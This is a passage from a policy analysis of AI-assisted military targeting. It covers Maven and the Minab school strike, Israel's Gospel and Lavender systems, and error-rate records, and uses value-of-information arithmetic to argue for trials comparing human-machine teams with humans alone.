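Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility in public. In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite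 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If the experts are right about the aim, more accurate missiles would not have saved the children, because the error was in the choice of target.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarizes remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer about Maven's role in the campaign. According to the officer, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, suggested which unit should strike each target and proposed how. The New York Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, and the people who used it were part of a human-machine team. Nobody has publicly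 established whether Maven played any part in selecting the school.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error. They say the compound was probably on a list of targets that the United States had compiled over decades. The school had once been inside the compound's perimeter. Analysts failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search might have revealed the school. This is a prediction, because AI may never have been used to check the site. The military mostly used it to find unknown or moving targets, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images of the site.

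In 2019, one analyst noticed the changes. But according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because it was in a system that wasn't connected to theirs. Software that searched both systems might have found the note.

Other sources told Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, people overrode a correct automated warning rather than trusting a machine too much.

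Yet the Pentagon's unpublished report blames overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old images, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026.

These explanations are compatible. Officers could have trusted Maven to assemble attacks quickly while ignoring alerts about the age of the data. The software and its users would then have missed the same error, because the target database still listed the school as part of the compound. Anyone who used that database as ground truth would have scored the strike as correct and an objection to it as a mistake.

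No one knows whether people working without AI would have spared the school. They would have used the same outdated database. But they could not have prepared 1,000 targets in a day, so they might have had time to check this one, or might never have reached it.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26, 2026, though the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By then the military had also not ordered a standard review, in which intelligence analysts examine all the evidence about a strike. An official told Cohen that the internal investigation was meant to replace this review and was taking longer because the failures went back years. Cohen's other sources said that both could have happened at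 once, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel produces potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", Airwars reports. Lavender identifies people with apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage listed 37,000 of them.

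An error rate for Lavender is public only because intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who revealed the system in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system had correctly linked about 90% of them to Hamas. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

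If the officers' figure is right and applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so this is not a count of false engagements. It also leaves out fighters Lavender missed.

Above all, it lacks a comparison with lists that analysts compiled by hand. If those lists were wrong 15% of the time, Lavender was more accurate than people alone. If they were wrong 5% of the time, Lavender doubled the error rate. The number of mistakes also depends on the length of the list. If analysts could compile only 5,000 names by hand and 15% were wrong, they would have listed 750 people by mistake instead of 3,700.

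The army and its critics also disagree about how much the human check contributed. One Israeli intelligence officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. If every reviewer accepted every target, the team's error rate would be the same as the machine's. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, which is a quarter of the time the officer spent on each target and said made no difference.

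### The records a force would need

The case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, shows how little militaries record about their use of AI. He died in February 2024, when American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used in the strike, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

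A force that can't tell which strikes involved AI can't compare them with the rest. Even a force that can tell would be making an unfair comparison if it used AI for fleeting targets and people alone for fixed ones. Comparing Iran in 2026 with Iraq in 2003 has the same flaw, because the enemy, the weapons and the intelligence were all different. Minab is one terrible mistake among thousands of strikes, and there is no record of how many other mistakes there were or how people without AI would have chosen among the same targets. Lewis told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't say whether its tools are "making things better or worse".

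What is missing is a matched record, meaning decisions made with and without AI about similar targets in similar conditions. A force would need to keep the following data:

| Record | What it would allow investigators to do |
|---|---|
| Every target considered, including those rejected | Calculate error rates per decision as well as per attack |
| The software version, its output and its confidence | Identify which decisions involved AI, and estimate the machine's own error rate |
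| The analyst's judgment before seeing the output | Estimate the error rate of the human alone |
| The final decision and the time spent on it | Measure how often people accept or override advice, and whether haste matters |
| The age and source of the intelligence, and any warnings dismissed | Separate bad data from bad judgment |
| The type of target, location, weather and urgency | Compare like with like |
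| Evidence gathered afterwards, including on some rejected targets, from sources that neither the analyst nor the software used | Establish the ground truth |

Some of this would take little effort. The agency that took over Maven already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, and a similar label could stay attached to a target through to the strike. Recording analysts' judgments before they see the software's output would take more time, but a force could do it for a random sample of targets.

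A record of individual judgments would still not measure the volume effect, because it can't show how many targets people would have attacked without the software. To measure that effect, the force would have to give units the software in random order and compare the total number of mistaken attacks between units that have it and units that don't yet.

The two militaries struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war. If they had prepared a random half of those targets without AI, and investigators had found out whether each strike was a mistake, the investigators could probably have detected a fall in mistaken strikes from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would have taken about seven times as many strikes.

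## How much the answer is worth to military policy

Keeping matched records and running large trials would take crews and analysts away from other work, so an army has to judge whether the answer is worth the trouble. The *value of information* measures this. It is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the people making it first learn the answer to a question:

value of information = expected result of deciding after learning the answer − expected result of deciding now

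By this measure, an answer that would not change the decision is worth nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose an army is deciding whether to give its crews targeting software. Its analysts think there is a 60% chance that human-machine teams would prevent 4 critical mistakes per 1,000 engagements, compared with crews alone, and a 40% chance that they would add 6. If the army fields the software now, the number of mistakes it can expect to prevent per 1,000 engagements is:

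0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0

Leaving the software in storage also prevents none, so neither choice is better. If the army could learn the truth first, it would field the software only if teams made fewer mistakes:

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 2.4 mistakes avoided per 1,000 engagements.

Real studies sometimes get the answer wrong. If a study is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, it has four possible outcomes:

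| | Teams are better | Teams are worse |
|---|---|---|
| Study favors the software | 48% | 8% |
| Study opposes the software | 12% | 32% |

An army that followed the study would field the software only in the cases in the first row, and would prevent 0.48 × 4 − 0.08 × 6 = 1.44 mistakes per 1,000 engagements. This is only 60% of the value of perfect knowledge, even though the study is right four times out of five. A study that was right half the time would have no value.

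If the analysts are already 95% sure that teams are better, fielding the software immediately would prevent 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = 3.5 mistakes per 1,000 engagements. Deciding with perfect knowledge would prevent 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, only 0.3 more. The study that is right 80% of the time would prevent no additional mistakes, because even after an unfavorable result there would be an 83% chance that teams were better, and the army should still field the software. A study would have to be right about 93% of the time before its result could change the decision.

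Someone who is 95% sure that teams are worse would gain just as little from research, since even perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.2 avoided mistakes per 1,000 engagements. People at either extreme have little reason to pay for research if their confidence is justified. An official who feels 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60% will turn down a study worth 1.44 avoided mistakes per 1,000 engagements.

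These figures assume that leaders act on the study's result. If there is only a 25% chance that they will, the study's expected value falls from 1.44 to 0.36 mistakes prevented per 1,000 engagements. The Iran war began at a pace of 13,000 engagements a month. At that pace, the study would prevent about 19 mistakes a month if leaders were certain to follow it and about 5 if the chance was 25%.

The value of the answer also depends on which result leaders would act on. If an army already plans to field the software, only an unfavorable result could change its decision, so the right number to multiply by is the chance that leaders would act on an unfavorable result. If the army plans to do without the software, the right number is the chance that they would act on a favorable one.

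Waiting for an answer can also lead to more mistakes. If an army is 60% confident that the software reduces mistakes, waiting makes no difference on average, because fielding the software now would bring no expected benefit. At 95% confidence, waiting leads to an average of 3.5 additional mistakes per 1,000 engagements, and knowing the answer for certain would afterwards prevent only 0.3 per 1,000. An army that waited for 1,000 engagements would need about 11,700 more to make up the loss. If it has good reason to be that confident, it should field the software while studying it.

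### The decisions it could change

In late 2026, the US military was moving quickly to field autonomous weapons. In June, President Trump had directed it to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's initiatives to speed up the use of drones and AI while Congress considered safeguards. In November, Hegseth issued a memo to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

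The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (rewritten in 2023), requires a special review of some autonomous weapons before the military can field them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defense bill that would write this review into law and set criteria for testing. The draft would require the Pentagon's test office to make sure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft bill in June, but it had not become law by early December.

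A reviewer deciding whether to approve an autonomous weapon needs to know how its errors compare with those of the soldiers or crews it would replace. But the directive's review covers weapons, while most of the evidence on human-machine teams is about decision-support systems. Horowitz and Kahn stress in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that systems such as Maven are not weapons. They help choose targets, which people then pass to whoever operates the weapons. An army could therefore review every weapon thoroughly and still not know whether its targeting software helps choose the wrong targets. The Senate draft could help close this gap because it covers military AI as well as weapons.

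Congress is also deciding how much human control to require. The Senate draft would make the military build systems that people can supervise, interrupt and switch to manual control. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide, but would let commanders waive that rule and would exempt defensive systems that have to react immediately.

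Comparing human-machine teams with machines alone would help legislators decide where to require human supervision. If a supervisor prevented mistakes with a drone that hunts vehicles but caused them with a ship's missile defenses, Congress could require supervision for the drone and exempt the missile defenses. Horowitz and Kahn complain that the Senate draft contains dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation". If error rates were measured, Congress could replace some of that detail with a limit on mistakes and let the military work out how to meet it.

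Training is easier to change because commanders can do it without a new law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* faults the military for being slow to apply lessons from recent fighting to its training and doctrine. But an army can't design good training until it knows which mistake its crews make. In Qazi's trials in Pakistan, doctors followed bad advice, while the clinicians in Kenya mostly ignored good advice. Teaching crews to doubt the software would help those who follow bad advice but harm those who already ignore good advice. A trial that counted both kinds of mistake would show which training to give.

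The answer could also change procurement rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to make companies prove, before they win a contract, that their AI meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Companies would also have to list their tests, their training data and the system's known failures. These requirements mostly describe the software, and an army could also require data on the error rate of ordinary crews who use it. The group warns that rules become harder to impose once programs gain supporters and forces depend on them. If so, evidence about those errors is worth more before the army signs the contract.

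The UN talks have a longer timetable. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked treaty negotiations. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

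This is weaker than a proposal made in October, when the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested negotiating a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold also reports that 163 countries voted that month for a UN resolution on the subject. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, though JURIST describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating it.

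Evidence on mistakes could affect what the experts write, especially about which weapons would need a person's approval. It is less likely to settle whether the instrument should be binding. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and the United States prefers voluntary norms, positions that a trial could not refute.

### Why the answer could be worth a lot

The answer is worth most when people are unsure of it and the wrong choice would have serious consequences. No military experiment has made the full comparison. Civilian evidence suggests that good software usually helps people on average, so the 60% in the example may be too low for familiar targets. But teams can do much worse than people alone when the software is wrong, and those cases could include the gravest mistakes in a war. It would be hard to justify being 95% sure of either answer.

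Governments are also about to spend heavily. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended a defense budget of about $1.07 trillion for 2027. It added about $92 billion to the Pentagon's request for a group of priorities that includes drones, defenses against drones, munitions, missile defense and shipbuilding. Only part of that money would buy autonomous systems or targeting software, but what the military buys now could affect its decisions for years.

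A study would be cheap by comparison. With 100 decisions per crew, it takes about 94 crews in each human arm to detect a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is 5 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions, close to the differences in the worked example. If 188 crews of three people each spend ten working days on the trial, at $1,000 per person per day, their time costs about $5.6 million. Even if actors, filming and analysis cost another three times that, the total would be about $23 million, or 0.002% of the recommended budget. These costs are guesses, but the study would still be cheap by comparison if they were ten times higher.

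Trained crews are the scarcer resource, and they have other work to do. The US Air Force already brings such crews together for its DASH experiments. Without recruiting anyone new, it could count the bad decisions or plans they produced with and without machines, and how many of those would have killed civilians or friendly troops.

### What could make it worth little

Competition between states may make leaders unwilling to act on unfavorable findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a Pentagon that treats AI as a race in which delay is worse than going ahead with safety and oversight questions unresolved. Low prices may have the same effect. Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, according to *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 article by the donor-advisory organization Founders Pledge. An army losing ground would probably keep using such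 a weapon even if a study found that it attacked more civilians than human soldiers did.

Military rivalry reduces the value of asking whether to field a weapon, but it has less effect on choices about how to use one. An army in a hurry still has to pick a supplier, design a display and decide when crews must check the software's advice, and choosing better need not slow it down. Even commanders who care only about winning have a reason to avoid mistakes, because a missile that hits a farmer's truck is no longer available to use against a tank. That waste matters more when stocks are small, and the Senate Appropriations Committee says the fighting in 2026 exposed how small American munitions stocks are.

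Armies have a mixed record of following evidence. The US Army kept relying on Patriot's automatic mode despite Hawley's warnings, but the international force in Afghanistan changed its tactics to reduce civilian harm. Two cases are too few to estimate how likely leaders are to act on unwelcome results, but they suggest the chance is above zero and well below 100%.

Secrecy is a smaller problem for the army that runs a study than for everyone else. A classified result can still change that army's training or stop it from buying a bad product. It can't inform Congress as a whole, allied forces or the experts drafting the UN instrument, and outsiders can't check the methods. This concern is realistic, since the Pentagon has not published its report on the school in Minab.

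Selective publication would be worse, because the public would see only the favorable results. An army could limit the damage by announcing every trial before it starts, even if the details stay secret. Outsiders would then have some reason to suspect that a trial had gone badly if they knew it had finished but saw no result.

Results can also become outdated, because software that companies update every month may have different faults by the time a trial ends. Horowitz and Kahn add that putting large language models into autonomous weapons would greatly expand the testing needed, with no clear military benefit so far.

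However, findings about people probably last longer than findings about software. The automated checklist that misled pilots in 1992 had little in common with ChatGPT, but doctors made a similar mistake with ChatGPT in 2025. A trial that found the best way to warn crews about doubtful advice might remain useful after the army replaced the software, unlike a trial that measured only the accuracy of one version.

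Some objections don't depend on error rates. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). For people who hold that view regardless of how many mistakes the weapon makes, a trial is worth nothing. Others may weigh the loss of human control, or the risk of a wider war, against the benefit of fewer mistakes, and the formula can include such drawbacks.

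Suppose a government considers the cost of fielding the software as bad as 1 additional mistake per 1,000 engagements. Fielding it is then as good as preventing 3 mistakes per 1,000 engagements if teams are better, and as bad as adding 7 if they are worse, so perfect knowledge is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of 2.4. If the government considers the cost as bad as 4 or more mistakes, even the best result could not justify fielding the software, so the answer is worth nothing to it.

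Part of the risk of a wider war comes from mistakes, since one false engagement against a nuclear power's ship could start one. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false. A single override like that could matter more than thousands of ordinary decisions, but a trial would be unlikely to capture it. War could also start without any misidentification, for example if two sides with fast weapons attacked each other's lawful targets too quickly for their leaders to stop the fighting.

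Despite these objections, the answer is still very useful for choosing workflows, training and products. It is less useful for deciding whether the United States should field such systems at all, because its leaders seem to have largely decided that already.

### What funders say

Founders Pledge investigated the field for donors about four years before its 2026 article. The summary of its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* calls the risks of AI in warfare "under-studied and under-funded". It argues that the largest organizations concentrate on humanitarian issues and a ban. Few researchers study other dangers, such as automation bias and threats to nuclear stability, and they receive even less money. The report also found a shortage of people with the right skills.

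It recommends that donors pay for research on strategic risks, meaning those that make war between major powers or the use of nuclear weapons more likely. It also recommends confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding. It advises against making a binding ban the priority, and favors working with the countries most likely to build these weapons over trying to include every country. The outcome in Geneva in November is consistent with these doubts about a treaty, though the talks will continue for two more years.

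In the 2026 article, Matt Lerner, who leads research at Founders Pledge, says the organization has paid for unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese and for work on controlling nuclear escalation. He credits years of such work for the commitment by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Founders Pledge has an interest in this explanation because it funded some of the dialogues, and nobody can know whether the two leaders would have made the commitment without them.

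A trial of error rates isn't among Founders Pledge's priorities, although its list of neglected risks includes automation bias. Its reasoning doesn't count against such a trial. If a nuclear war could kill millions of people, a donor may reasonably spend more on preventing one than on reducing mistaken attacks. But a military can fund a trial with a tiny part of its budget, though it has less reason to pay for independent research that might embarrass it.

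Donors could therefore concentrate on work that armies are unlikely to do or publish. With more money, the university researchers who tested Australian and West Point cadets could run larger experiments with software that is usually right, count false engagements and missed threats separately, and publish the results whatever they were. Donors could also pay for a public library of staged scenes, so that researchers in different countries could test different products on the same scenes.

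### Which study to run first

The answer could come from a laboratory trial with staged scenes, a field trial that gives the software to real units in random order, or an operational register, which is a matched record that an army keeps permanently.

Which is worth most depends on how likely each is to be right, how long it takes and how soon the army replaces the software. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 engagements a year, its initial confidence is 60% as before, and its leaders follow the results:

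| Study | Chance of being right | Time to a result | Mistakes avoided if the software lasts 2 years | Mistakes avoided if it lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | 70% | 6 months | 14 | 34 |
| Field trial | 90% | 18 months | 10 | 48 |
| Operational register | 65% | 12 months | 7 | 22 |

For example, the laboratory trial prevents 0.96 mistakes per 1,000 engagements. If the software lasts two years, 15,000 engagements remain when the result arrives, so the trial prevents about 14 mistakes in total.

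The probabilities and times are illustrative. The laboratory trial may be misleading because staged scenes leave out much of what happens in combat, and the register may be misleading because commanders choose when to use the software. The field trial is the most accurate, but if the software lasts two years, three-quarters of the engagements will be over before the trial ends. The field trial is worth more than the laboratory trial only if the software lasts longer than two and a half years.

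The ranking of the two trials could reverse again depending on how likely leaders are to act on each result. A laboratory trial can finish before the army has bought anything, when it is easiest to reject a system. If leaders were twice as likely to act on a laboratory trial as on a field trial, the laboratory trial would be worth more even if the software lasted four years.

For most armies in late 2026, the laboratory trial should therefore come first. It would also be wrong to give combat units software for an experiment if a cheaper test could have shown that the software made them attack more civilians. However, only the field trial would measure the volume effect.

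The register has the lowest value in the table, but an army should start one at the same time as the laboratory trial. A field trial depends on the same records, because researchers can't count mistaken attacks that nobody has investigated. The army would have to repeat the other studies when the software changes, but a register would keep working. It could also detect rare faults that appear only after tens of thousands of decisions.

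The Senate draft would create part of such a register. According to the Arms Control Association, it would set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. The repository would show how many failures people had reported, but not how many decisions they came from. The targeting records could supply that number for the software. Neither would record what analysts thought before they saw the software's output, so nobody could compare the team with the human alone.

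The UN timetable is another reason to start with a laboratory trial. A six-month trial that began in early 2027 would produce results while the experts were still drafting. An 18-month field trial after that would finish around the end of 2028, when the experts' mandate runs out.
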